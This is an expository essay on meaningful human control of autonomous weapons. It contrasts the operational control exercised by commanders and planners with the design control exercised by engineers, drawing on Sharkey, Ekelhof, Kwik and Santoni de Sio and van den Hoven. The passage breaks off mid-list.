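# Operational and design control over autonomous weapons, and how the two are meant to be coupled

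## What are autonomous weapons, and what does it mean to control them at two levels?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. People can still control such a weapon at two levels. Engineers, testers and procurement officials shape what the weapon can do. Commanders, planners and operators decide when, where and against what to use it. The philosopher Steven Umbrello argued in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (2021) that each kind of control is too weak alone, so armed forces and weapon designers should couple them.

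### Defined by what it does

Autonomous weapons are defined by their function. A remotely flown drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot picks every target, and an autonomous weapon need not contain artificial intelligence. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the convention's Group of Governmental Experts, characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those steps. Under that draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator sets the parameters of the target beforehand.

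Someone sets the parameters for an autonomous weapon's targets by describing a kind of object in terms that sensors can detect, such as a radar signal or a heat signature. The weapon attacks whatever matches this description, which specialists call a target profile. The person operating the weapon may therefore not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as the news outlet Anews explained in November 2026.

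According to an automatic transcript that the United Nations published, the chair of the Geneva experts addressed the definition of autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, hours before the group was due to adopt its final report. The chair said that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its makers intended. The chair also distinguished a particular formation that the attackers have chosen from a class of objects within which the system chooses what to hit. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a class still meets the definition.

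The United States uses a very similar definition, but clarifies that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervising operator can override it, provided it can select and engage targets without further input (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

One existing autonomous weapon is the Phalanx gun, which navies mount on warships as a last defence against incoming missiles. Its radar detects an object, its computer evaluates the threat, and the gun fires. Sharkey and Brehm (2014), in *Losing control of our humanity*, placed it among systems that finish this sequence within seconds, which leaves the crew little to do beyond switching the gun on and off. They also observed that armed forces had so far kept such systems to fairly empty surroundings, away from civilians.

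Soldiers launch a radar-seeking loitering munition towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source. One example is Israel's Harpy, which its manufacturer has advertised as a "fire and forget" weapon launched from a vehicle behind the battle zone. Unlike the Phalanx, which stays on the ship with its crew, the munition flies to a place its crew may not be able to see. Sharkey and Brehm pointed out that its users assume the signal comes from an anti-aircraft installation, and that detecting the signal does nothing else to establish whether the target is legitimate.

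Legitimacy here depends on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians. The Geneva draft affirms that these duties fall on states and people, not on machines.

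The duties are easier to keep for some targets than for others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), distinguished objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and military radars, from objects that are military only while someone uses them that way, such as a civilian bus that carries troops for a time but returns to civilian service before the strike. A missile in flight will not turn into a civilian object. A soldier may surrender or fall wounded, which is partly why the ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

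### The loop and Sharkey's five levels

Military writers usually describe the human role by where the person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's input at every stage. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then decides whether to engage it. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a supervisor watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, robots select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction", according to a definition quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026). An autonomous weapon may have a human on the loop or out of it.

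These terms describe a person's position, but not what that person knows or how long they have to think. Brehm and Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, complained in 2014 that "in the loop" could mean simply pressing a button, or even programming a weapon for a mission. Sharkey proposed a finer scale that sorts weapons by how people and software divide the choice of a target. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) gives a verdict on each level, based on research into human attention and reasoning.

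| Level | Who chooses the target | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
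| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejected level 3, even though it requires a human to approve every attack, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. He relied on an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. He thought a short time limit for a veto was worse, because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects in time, whereas the law presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. In the Iraq war, the American Patriot missile system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, which he blamed on the demand for fast vetoes.

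Level 1 is very demanding. The commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack, notice any change since the planning, have enough time to weigh the target's importance and the likely incidental harm, and be able to call the attack off quickly. In a working paper for Sharkey's committee, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) used a slightly modified version of the scale to propose if-then rules. Based on the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its tasks, these rules would determine the type of human control that the law requires for that particular use.

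The Phalanx scores badly on Sharkey's scale because its crew has at most a few seconds to stop it. Yet navies have used such guns for decades, and the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires senior review for most autonomous weapons, exempts supervised ones that defend crewed platforms against saturation attacks and fire only at materiel. The scale seems to omit some of the restraints on the gun. Engineers built it to shoot at fast incoming objects, and captains switch it on at sea, where there are usually few civilians. Neither restraint depends on how quickly a sailor reacts, though both may be less effective in a crowded strait or harbour.

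Umbrello noticed a second problem with the scale. It refers to "a human", but many people share the knowledge and the decisions in a modern air strike, so it is hard to say which human that would be.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" has become the name for the control people want over autonomous weapons. The British organisation Article 36 proposed the phrase in 2013, according to a Just Security post from a project at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Article 36 published a report called *Killer Robots* that April.

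In a briefing for the Geneva delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) derived the demand for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. Roff and Moyes deliberately left open what form of control between these extremes is necessary, writing that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have to work this out. They also asked whether the control should be over the technology itself or the wider situation in which someone applies it. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks.

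The think tank's researchers worried that an undefined phrase would remain a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. They argued that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range still has meaningful control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to act and relies entirely on sensors and computers for information. They thought a definition that excludes large numbers of weapons used without controversy for decades must have missed what is new about autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with Sharkey's insistence on full awareness of the target area, because the researchers took existing practice as evidence of what control is, while Sharkey judged weapons by the limits of human psychology.

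Their own proposal had three components. First, operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, designers and testers make the weapon controllable, and trainers prepare operators to control it. The first two components concern the people who use the weapon, while much of the third concerns people who may never be near a battlefield.

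### Two places to exercise control

Planners, commanders and operators exercise operational control when they choose a weapon, brief a mission, and launch and supervise the weapon. The people who specify, build, train and test a weapon exercise design control by shaping what it can and cannot do. Umbrello calls these two levels "levels of abstraction", meaning that each describes a system by a chosen set of features and leaves out the others. Neither is a level on Sharkey's scale. Umbrello's operational level covers all the planning and conduct of a mission, down to the pilot. Soldiers also use "operational" more narrowly, for the tier of command between the tactical and the strategic, and Roff and Moyes insisted that control over attacks belongs at the tactical tier.

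In an invented case, engineers have thoroughly tested the radar-hunting munition. It reliably recognises one family of radars and destroys itself after an hour without a target, and the engineers warn in its manual that some civilian airfields use radars of the same family. A staff officer launches it at an enemy battery based on a two-day-old report. The battery has left, but a nearby airfield is still transmitting, and the munition hits the airfield, as the manual would lead one to expect. The design was sound, but the officer used the weapon carelessly. In a second case, the staff confirm that the battery is there, make sure that no airfield is within the weapon's envelope (the area in which it can effectively reach a target), and limit its flight to ten minutes. But a software error that the testers missed causes the munition to exceed both its time limit and its boundary, which no amount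 of care in planning could have prevented.

Although operational and design control plainly depend on each other, scholars came to study them separately, partly because they start from different places. Writers on military practice begin with a mission and ask how an armed force finds targets, estimates civilian harm and picks munitions. They treat the weapon as something the planner already has. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, objected that the debate looked only at the platform and its technical capabilities, and neglected the human responsibility to decide on a weapon's use. Merel Ekelhof's 2019 work on air operations, which Umbrello draws on, likewise shifts attention from the single operator to the military organisation.

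Writers on design ethics start with the technology itself. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what a system must be like for it to respond to people's moral reasons and for its actions to be traceable to someone who understood it. Umbrello uses their account for his design level and connects it with value sensitive design, a method in which engineers identify whose values a product affects and treat those values as requirements. The account is general enough that others have applied it to self-driving cars, so there is little need for it to cover the daily work of a targeting staff in detail.

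Secrecy probably widens the distance between the people involved, so that a philosopher may never see the requirements document and a planner may never meet the programmer. Roff and Moyes noted that much of the information about what autonomous weapons can do is classified or speculative, and that national security and commercial confidentiality can limit the public discussion that value sensitive design relies on.

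Umbrello describes the earlier accounts of meaningful human control as generally "isolated frameworks", which is a little unfair to some of them. Roff and Moyes had already written that nobody can fully address a lack of control in the use of a weapon without considering its earlier design and development, and the think tank's list included design and testing alongside the operator's judgement. But neither worked out how to turn a commander's intentions into something an engineer can build and test, or how the limits of the finished weapon then constrain the commander. Umbrello tries to work out both, and has to answer whether the two kinds of control can be joined so that a weapon acting alone still does what people mean it to do.

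## How do armed forces exercise control during operations?

In a planned air strike, staff officers, lawyers and commanders make most of the important decisions before the aircraft takes off. The pilot may then bomb a building without seeing it. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof used a strike of this kind to argue that attention should move from the single operator to the organisation. She described it in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 blog post that gives her own views and comes from a draft of her 2019 article.

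Few writers have described what aircrew do during a strike, so Ekelhof based that part of her account mainly on interviews. For the wider project, she talked to more than fifty practitioners, attended targeting courses, and watched exercises and war games. Her account outlines a typical strike rather than a particular mission.

### Planning before the briefing

Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes the planning, drawing on NATO's doctrine and the experience of officers who apply it. The North Atlantic Council, where every member state is represented, first decides that military intervention is necessary, sets the aims and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The commander of the joint force turns those aims into military objectives. Intelligence staff study how the enemy's systems fit together, sometimes for months, and propose targets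 that would serve the objectives. They check that the intelligence is correct, and legal advisers and other staff check each target against the law, the rules of engagement and the risk to civilians. The commander then approves, rejects or suspends each target at a coordination board meeting.

Planners next work out the type and number of weapons that would have the desired effect on the target without unacceptable harm to civilians, a step called weaponeering. They also predict the likely harm to civilians in a collateral damage estimate, which the commander uses to judge whether the attack is proportionate. The commander assigns the target to the air, land, maritime or special operations forces, whose own planners go through similar steps in more detail. Ekelhof cited an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, though the estimate came from an intelligence specialist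 at the Pentagon.

### A strike through cloud

Ekelhof's pilot flies an F-16 armed with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves by GPS, against a military compound. Before take-off the pilot receives a package with six items:

- a description of the compound, with everything the staff know about it
- its coordinates
- a collateral damage estimate, which is low as long as the crew follow the precautions that planners have set
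- the weaponeering solution, which in this case is the JDAMs
- the desired point of impact, from which planners identify aim points
- the weather forecast, which is for a night of heavy rain with cloud over most or all of the sky

The pilot then goes through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find the compound, the pilot flies into the weapon's envelope using coordinates already in the navigation system. To fix it, a crew would normally point the aircraft's sensors at the target and identify it. In a night strike like this one, the pilot typically does not confirm the target by eye and relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and staff checks made before take-off. Tracking means keeping that identification up to date, but a compound does not move, so the pilot mostly keeps flying.

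In the target step, intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already considered the law, the likely harm to civilians and the danger to friendly forces. The pilot only has to load the coordinates and the bomb's course, angle and speed at impact, and may have done this on the ground. Commanders who worry about civilian harm may reserve the final permission to strike for a senior level, but when the risk is low, as in this case, they often let the pilot strike without asking again. The pilot therefore has some formal discretion but almost no new information to base a decision on.

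To engage, the pilot waits for the onboard computer to indicate the best moment, then presses the release switch ("pickling"). The pilot probably does not see the compound or its surroundings. The bomb then uses satellite signals to steer to the coordinates. In the last step, the pilot may be able to report only that the bomb hit, and other units may have to assess the damage.

### Control spread over an organisation

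This pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. The role looks uncomfortably close to that of the person pressing a "fire" button, which Article 36 had ruled out as an example of control. Ekelhof thought one could argue either way about whether the pilot exercises control. Pressing a switch on a computer's cue is hardly an informed judgement, but the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and may have received enough information to be sure that the attack is lawful.

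She proposed asking how the military organisation keeps control over the critical decisions in targeting, and thought that asking about the pilot was probably a mistake. Many people make these decisions at different times. Some of the most important have no direct connection with firing, because staff develop and approve a target before anyone considers which weapon to use. She called this distributed control, and the F-16 pilot has a small share of it.

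Some evidence from operations supports her view. The Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, examined data on US drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan. According to Ekelhof, it concluded that reducing civilian casualties depends on the entire process, including planning and training, not just the aircraft. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* extends the argument with an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. It considers the control exercised by the weapon's designers and by the campaign planner who authorised strikes in remote areas, as well as by the operator.

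On the cloudy night, however, the pilot is at their least informed. The target is fixed, the expected harm is low, the bomb needs no aiming and the weather hides the ground. In clear weather, a pilot might see a bus pulling up at the gate and decide not to release the bomb. Ekelhof recognised that pilots in other missions may do much more to keep an attack lawful. Her case shows that armed forces accept some strikes in which the pilot has little control, but not that pilots usually have little control or that armed forces are right to accept such strikes.

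Spreading control over many people also makes some mistakes harder to catch. If the intelligence staff mistake a school for a barracks, a pilot above the clouds cannot notice the error. Ekelhof warned that each decision in the chain limits the decisions after it, and that software may make this worse. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, set out to automate the review of drone video. A program that selects which footage an analyst sees, or labels a person "combatant", influences which targets reach the commander's list. She thought armed forces could lose control in this way even without autonomous weapons, but that good software might also increase control by giving staff a clearer picture of the battlefield.

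### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The strike on the compound is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff identify a target early enough to investigate it and schedule the attack. Dynamic targeting is for targets that staff did not expect, or that they knew were somewhere in the area but did not find in time to schedule an attack. Staff follow largely the same steps, under the same law, objectives and rules of engagement, but they have to work much faster because a target such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel may be gone within minutes.

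When less is planned in advance, the pilot's briefing may give only the coordinates of an area and the hours to spend there. When a target appears, commanders send the pilot only the details needed for an effective attack. The pilot may not know the type of target or why the commander wants to hit it. Less prior planning therefore does not guarantee the pilot more control, and other people may still do most of the checking in less time.

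Armed forces cannot always choose the slower method. According to Ekelhof, NATO members found that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. Prepared targets also go out of date. For example, insurgents using a hospital as a command centre may leave, and local people may have moved back in a week later.

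A radar-hunting munition and a pilot waiting for a dynamic mission both take off without a particular target. In dynamic targeting, though, people learn of the specific launcher or vehicle before they attack it, and someone judges that attack, however hastily. An autonomous weapon can attack an object that nobody knew was there.

### Replacing the pilot and the bomb

If an uncrewed aircraft flew itself to the compound in Ekelhof's example and dropped the same bomb on the same coordinates, the decision would hardly change, because the pilot contributed so little to it. But this aircraft would not count as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a target that people defined beforehand.

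All six steps change if an air force instead sends a loitering munition to search a valley for mobile air-defence vehicles. The air force's staff do not know which vehicles are there, so they give the munition a target profile, which might combine a vehicle's shape, heat, speed and radar signature.

| Step | F-16 and guided bomb | Autonomous weapon with a target profile |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The pilot flies to coordinates from the planners | The weapon searches an area |
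| Fix | Staff identified the compound before take-off | Software compares sensor data with the profile |
| Track | The compound stays where it is | Software follows a vehicle, which may drive towards civilians |
| Target | Lawyers and the commander judged this strike | Lawyers and the commander judged the strikes that might occur |
| Engage | The pilot presses the release switch | The weapon attacks with no further input |
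| Assess | Staff find out what happened to a known target | Staff may first have to find out what the weapon hit |

*Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) describes the middle of this process as a sequence of sensing, analysis and force that runs without people in an "envelope" of time and space. This envelope is different from the weapon's envelope. People still set the objectives, choose the weapon and decide to launch it. Umbrello relies on this continuity when he places autonomous weapons inside the same military planning.

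The collateral damage estimate is harder to adapt. For the compound, planners can consider one type of bomb, one point of impact and the buildings around it. For the valley, they have to consider every place where the munition might meet a matching vehicle, including the road past a school, at any time before it runs out of fuel. The ICRC holds that when users activate a weapon, they must anticipate whether every possible strike would be lawful, over the whole area and period, and allow for changes that they could reasonably foresee. It treats each selection and engagement of a target as an attack that begins at activation, although it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as a single attack and when it starts.

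Lawyers also disagree about whether a profile is specific enough. The law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a "specific military objective". According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), some lawyers think a class of targets can count as such an objective, while others think an autonomous weapon needs one specific target. On the stricter reading, the air force could not lawfully send its munition after whatever air-defence vehicles happen to be in the valley.

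This seriously weakens any defence of autonomous weapons that relies on the example of Ekelhof's pilot. The pilot did not need to know much because other people in the organisation knew which compound the bomb would hit and had judged that strike. When the munition picks a vehicle in the valley, nobody in the organisation knows in advance which vehicle it will hit, so distributing control among many people does not help.

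Planners also face uncertainty when they target a compound with a bomb. Their damage estimate may be wrong, a family may move in after they finish planning, or the bomb may miss. But the bomb will not search elsewhere for a similar target, so planners know roughly where any mistake would cause harm.

### How a commander selects and sets up a weapon

If commanders cannot judge the particular strike, they need other ways to limit its effects. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, combined proposals from official statements, policy papers and academic articles published between 2013 and 2021. He found five recurring elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. He arranged them in the order a commander would deal with them.

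Ekelhof described control as distributed across an organisation, while Kwik focused on one person, the "Deployer", who decides to use the autonomous weapon. The Deployer is normally the officer with authority to select and adjust weapons. The two accounts are compatible, because Kwik saw the Deployer's decision as the culmination of much earlier work by other people. His account makes it easier to see what an individual officer must do.

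The Deployer first finds out how the weapon works, what the area is like, and how the weapon would react to that area and to enemy interference. Kwik repeated a well-known story, which may not be true, about a neural network that seemed to distinguish friendly from enemy tanks but had learned to distinguish sunny from overcast skies, so that an officer who knew only its test score would have badly misjudged it.

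The next step is weaponeering, which Kwik considered the most powerful form of control because the Deployer can refuse to use the weapon. In Ekelhof's account, planners ask which weapon will produce the desired effect. Kwik's Deployer also asks whether an autonomous weapon suits the surroundings, and rejects it if it does not.

If the Deployer accepts the weapon, Kwik's "context control" offers three ways to restrict it:

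- **Settings.** The Deployer can limit the types of target, forbid certain munitions, or order the weapon to hold fire until an enemy fires on it. The Deployer can also stop it from learning during the mission, which may make it less adaptable but more predictable.
- **The mission.** The Deployer can confine the weapon to a small area, shorten its active time, or send soldiers to keep civilians out with a perimeter.
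- **A live link.** An operator can watch the weapon and intervene, provided that the connection holds and the operator has enough time and information.

In the material Kwik reviewed, writers disagreed most about the live link. Some considered it essential, others denied that the law requires it, and Kwik left the question open. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the stricter side, arguing that human input at earlier stages "cannot substitute" for control in use.

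Kwik treated predictability as a result of good awareness and suitable restrictions, and thought that a commander can make up for a poor understanding of the weapon by restricting it more tightly. This is plausible up to a point, but the commander must still know that the restrictions will hold. For example, an officer who does not know how well a munition recognises vehicles can still send it over an empty stretch of sea, but must know that it will stay there. Kwik also cited his earlier work with Tom van Engers, in which they argued that a weapon too opaque for the commander to understand cannot be used lawfully at all. The ICRC similarly compares using such a weapon to blind firing.

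Kwik gave every statement equal weight, whoever made it. His framework therefore summarises well what governments, campaigners and scholars have asked for, but it does not show whether a commander under pressure could do all of it.

### Limits in place of a chosen target

These restrictions address the problem of the unknown strike. Planners who cannot say which vehicle the munition will hit can still restrict which vehicles are at risk, where, and when. The idea has support beyond Kwik. In June 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC held a workshop in Stockholm on what human control requires in practice. According to Grounded Curiosity, the joint report that followed, SIPRI (2020), includes limits on the type of target among its recommended controls.

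Limits on area and time reduce the number of chances for error and the harm an error causes, but they do not make the weapon any better at recognising its target. Suppose the munition searches a square of ten kilometres by ten for an hour, and vehicles that resemble the target appear at a steady rate throughout the square. If planners reduce the search to five kilometres by five for fifteen minutes, the munition should meet about a sixteenth as many of these vehicles, because it searches a quarter of the area for a quarter of the time. If they also move the square away from the village, fewer people will be near any mistake. But the software is still as likely as before to misidentify each similar vehicle it meets.

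Armed forces already limit how they use autonomous weapons. The ICRC reports that they keep most of these weapons away from civilians and generally use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and operators supervise almost all of them and can intervene. Mines, like other autonomous weapons, strike whatever triggers their sensors, but armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions, causing terrible harm to civilians.

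The reply is strongest when the target will remain lawful from launch to impact, as a warship on the open sea probably will. People are a much harder case, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look, to a sensor, much like one about to raise it and shoot. A shorter flight leaves less time for a surrender but does not help the weapon recognise one. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It has similar doubts about objects that count as military only because of how they are used.

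Commanders also have a reason to resist tight limits. If they shrank the search area until it contained only one possible target, they could judge the strike in advance, almost as they could with Ekelhof's compound. But they would have to know where the target was, and part of the appeal of a searching weapon is that it can find targets they have been unable to locate. The ICRC (2019) warned that uncertainty about the target, time and place of an attack grows as a weapon gains freedom of action in time and space. That freedom also makes the weapon useful for hunting mobile targets. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC reports growing military interest in offensive loitering munitions and in wider ranges of targets and situations, and fears that this will erode the present restraints.

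A commander can impose only the limits that the weapon is designed to accept. Kwik concluded that the Deployer must choose a different weapon if lawful use depends on excluding a type of vehicle or shortening the flight and the makers provided no way to do so.

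## How can control be built into a weapon at design?

Engineers decide which limits can be set on a weapon and how it behaves within them, often years before anyone plans an attack with it. To build in control, they need a description of a controllable weapon that they can turn into hardware and software. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that "meaningful human control" gave designers no such description. They proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the right human reasons. Tracing requires at least one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for what it does.

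### Guidance control

Both conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. In their theory, people are responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. The process that produces the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a person with a strong reason to act differently would recognise it and act on it. The process must also be the person's own, which means they have taken responsibility for deciding in that way.

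An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs help and agree that helping is right, yet be unable to go outside. Their decisions do not respond to a reason they accept. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else put there. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they knowingly chose a random process.

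Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists: they think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Some philosophers think people must have a special human power to escape such causes in order to be responsible. If they are right, handing part of a decision to a machine might remove responsibility for that part, however well the machine worked. A compatibilist can instead ask whether the whole process, including the machine, responds to reasons as it should.

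Fischer and Ravizza wrote about processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon as part of the process through which people decide and act, citing work in cognitive science that describes the mind as extending into tools. This is probably the most questionable step in their argument. Unlike a brain, which belongs to one person for life, a weapon passes between programmers, procurement officials and officers who may never meet, so it is unclear whose process it is part of.

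### Tracking

To satisfy the tracking condition, a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The condition applies no matter how many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the system's effects.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use, a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows the previous year's final between the same players. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and switches off, believing that he is this year's champion. Federer does go on to win, so the belief is true, and it was reasonable. But the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore held that a person knows a proposition P only if four conditions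 hold:

- P is true.
- The person believes P.
- If P were false, the person would not believe it.
- If P were true, the person would believe it.

The last two conditions concern what would happen if circumstances were different. In the military version, P might be "children are present at the target". A weapon's sensors and software must indicate children if there are any, and not if there are none. The weapon's behaviour must also vary with people's reasons. If the figures at the target are young men carrying explosives, the commander may have reason to attack after all, and the system has to accommodate that change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such software is probabilistic, so somebody has to set a threshold for reliability.

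A ship's defensive gun on the open sea probably meets the tracking condition. The captain wants to destroy only incoming missiles. The gun fires at objects that approach the ship very fast, so it would not fire at a fishing boat, and far from shore almost nothing except a missile approaches that fast.

The radar-hunting munition fails the condition in the hypothetical case where it hits an airfield. The commander wants to destroy a battery because it threatens friendly aircraft, but the munition responds only to a signal.

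Engineers can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might still be under control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Likewise, the munition would come much closer to tracking the commander's reasons in an area where only the enemy's air defences transmit.

### Tracing

The tracing condition replaces the requirement that a decision process be a person's own. Philosophers use the term for cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the time of a crash, but the driver's responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink. In the version for autonomous systems, at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both of these requirements:

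- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

A weapon can satisfy this condition even when it is used to commit a war crime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The commander understands the weapon and is plainly culpable. They think the weapon also satisfies the tracking condition, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. Meaningful human control is therefore necessary for acceptable use, but not sufficient.

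The condition can also fail when everyone means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that officers will make the morally important decisions. The officers accept this responsibility, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. The necessary knowledge is split between the two groups, and no one person has all of it, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

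Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that a person can control a weapon from far away and long before an attack. But they doubted that following a targeting procedure would be enough, because commanders might not be able to carry it out. They cited Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. The list includes its range and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision it may need, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

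Designers can make it easier for operators to check how a weapon will behave. Airliners, for example, carry collision avoidance systems that steer them away from other aircraft in an emergency. Pilots should check beforehand that such a system will let them do what they ought to do, but they have to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of the answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven inferred that designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. For a radar-hunting munition, this might mean a screen that lists, in words an officer understands, the kinds of radar it will attack, including any civilian ones.

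### Proximal and distal reasons

A munition may turn north for several reasons at once: its operator has just redrawn the search area, a commander wants the enemy's air defences destroyed before dawn, and the law protects a town to the south. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, credits Mecacci and Santoni de Sio with a scale that orders such reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Proximal reasons, such as the operator's intention to turn the munition, are simple and usually close in time to the behaviour. Distal reasons, such as the commander's plan or a state's laws, are more complex and usually come earlier. Because only the order of the reasons matters, an intention can be proximal even if the system responds slowly, as when a rover on Mars takes about 14 minutes to respond to someone on Earth who wants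 to steer it around a crater.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to "dual-mode" cars, which either a person or software can drive. In 2016, a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise, and the Tesla's driver died. The software was only meant to assist him, and he was supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time.

The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, in that it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But it did not respond to his distal reason, which was to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry. It also did not detect that the driver was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the theory to AI agents, makes the general point that "proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking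 fails".

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that more human intervention does not always mean more control. For example, a car that stopped when it detected that the driver was not paying attention would be more autonomous, but it would also do more of what the driver wanted.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a child walking into a building after someone has fired at it. An ordinary projectile would still hit the building. A projectile that could detect the child and abort would be more autonomous, and would presumably do what the person who fired it would want. Devitt then considers a weapon that also works out which corner of the building to hit to reduce the harm, and asks whether people would still have meaningful control over it.

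The argument from cars works better for the projectile that aborts than for a weapon that finds its own targets. Aborting by mistake usually wastes a munition, and may also leave friendly troops exposed, but selecting the wrong target may kill people nobody wanted to attack. More autonomy brings more control only if the added functions respond to the relevant reasons, and a function that detects some grounds for stopping is easier to build than one that establishes all the grounds for attacking.

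Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketched a way for a car's software to rank reasons. The car ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then responds to the most proximal of those left. In their example, a tired driver passes a crash and wants to go home, but the law requires him to help, so the car overrides him and pulls over. They offered this as one possible policy and noted that others might give drivers more freedom.

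This ranking could be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose an operator sees a bus arrive at the target and presses the abort button. The operator's reason is proximal and conflicts with the commander's plan, so the weapon would ignore the button. The law is more distal than the plan and supports the operator, but software can apply it here only if it recognises the bus. A safer design would let a reason at any level stop an attack, and would start one only if the reasons at every level permit it. This design would cause some mistaken aborts, and an enemy who broke into the communications link could call off attacks.

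### A bounded domain

Tracking and tracing are still a long way from an engineering specification. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to bring them closer with four properties that designers can address throughout a system's life:

- The system has an explicit domain of situations in which it may operate, morally as well as technically, and the software stays within it.
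- People and software have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
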